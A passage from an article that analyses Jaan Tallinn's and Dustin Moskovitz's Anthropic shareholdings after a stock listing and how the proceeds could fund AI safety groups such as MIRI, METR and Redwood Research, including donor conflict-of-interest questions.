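| Fund's grants in 2022 | $16 million | 0.2 million | 0.1% |
| Fund's grants in 2024 | $41 million | 0.5 million | 0.26% |
| His reported giving to date | $140 million | 1.7 million | 0.9% |
| A tenth of the stake | $1.56 billion | 18.8 million | 10% |

If Tallinn sold a tenth of his shares each year at that price, he could give away 38 times what the fund granted in 2024. The reported lifetime total is probably too low, since $80 million in a single year would be more than half of it. But doubling that total would hardly change the comparison.

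In 2025, Remmelt Ellen asked why the fund's evaluators sometimes couldn't make grants they wanted to make, when Tallinn's net worth could evidently cover them. Tallinn blamed illiquidity and the price of cryptocurrency. So the shares he couldn't sell were already limiting his giving more than a year before the listing.

He also objected to the idea that the fund simply approves some applications and rejects others for lack of money. Its evaluators estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the fund combines their estimates to divide its budget. One group's first $200,000 might rank above another's second $200,000, for example. With more money, the fund moves further down the ranking, with no fixed point at which it runs out of things to fund. A larger budget is therefore fairly easy to use, but each further dollar goes to something the evaluators think is less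 valuable.

### Other people's Anthropic money

Donations like Tallinn's may also be less scarce than he expected, because Anthropic's other shareholders get richer in the same futures as he does. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the seven founders' combined stock at $99 billion at the last private price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of it, though the prospectus calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. At the same price, Tallinn's whole stake was worth about a seventh of what they had pledged.

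In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to almost $40 billion annually. Much of that money would go to causes such as global health, and some may never materialize. Even so, a few percent of it would match the most Tallinn could give alone.

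Tallinn may still be able to fund groups that other Anthropic shareholders avoid. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says Anthropic's staff will probably give little to organizations such as PauseAI or MIRI, which want AI development to stop or slow down. Tallinn has supported MIRI for years. His money is worth more to the field if he spends it on work that Anthropic's employees find uncomfortable than if he pays for research they would have funded anyway.

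METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Those categories don't include outside shareholders like Tallinn, but METR said it is usually stricter in practice. A group that checks Anthropic's safety claims would have a conflict of interest if it depended on the price of Anthropic's stock, even if the donor never mentioned the company. Tallinn can reduce that conflict by selling the shares first and donating cash.

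### What Tallinn and Moskovitz have announced

In the week after the listing, CzechCrunch reported that Tallinn had not announced what he would do with the money. There is no public record of a sale or a new pledge tied to the shares, and none is expected before the lock-up ends. Anthropic already made up most of his wealth in September 2026, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* (2026), so his plans for giving now depend largely on the company's share price.

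Moskovitz hasn't announced a plan for his shares either. If he did move $500 million of them to a nonprofit in 2025 and it kept them all, it would have had between 35 and 89 million shares after the split, worth $2.9 billion to $7.4 billion at the offer price. The nonprofit's stake could be above or below the 0.5 percent threshold, so it might be free to sell months before Tallinn is.

Moskovitz depends much less on those shares for his giving. Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion since 2011, mostly from the fortune he made at Facebook, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, Smith reports. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to one AI safety group, Redwood Research, almost as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted in all of 2024. Moskovitz could therefore have paid for a large program of safety research without investing in Anthropic, so the proceeds are a weaker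 justification for his investment than for Tallinn's.
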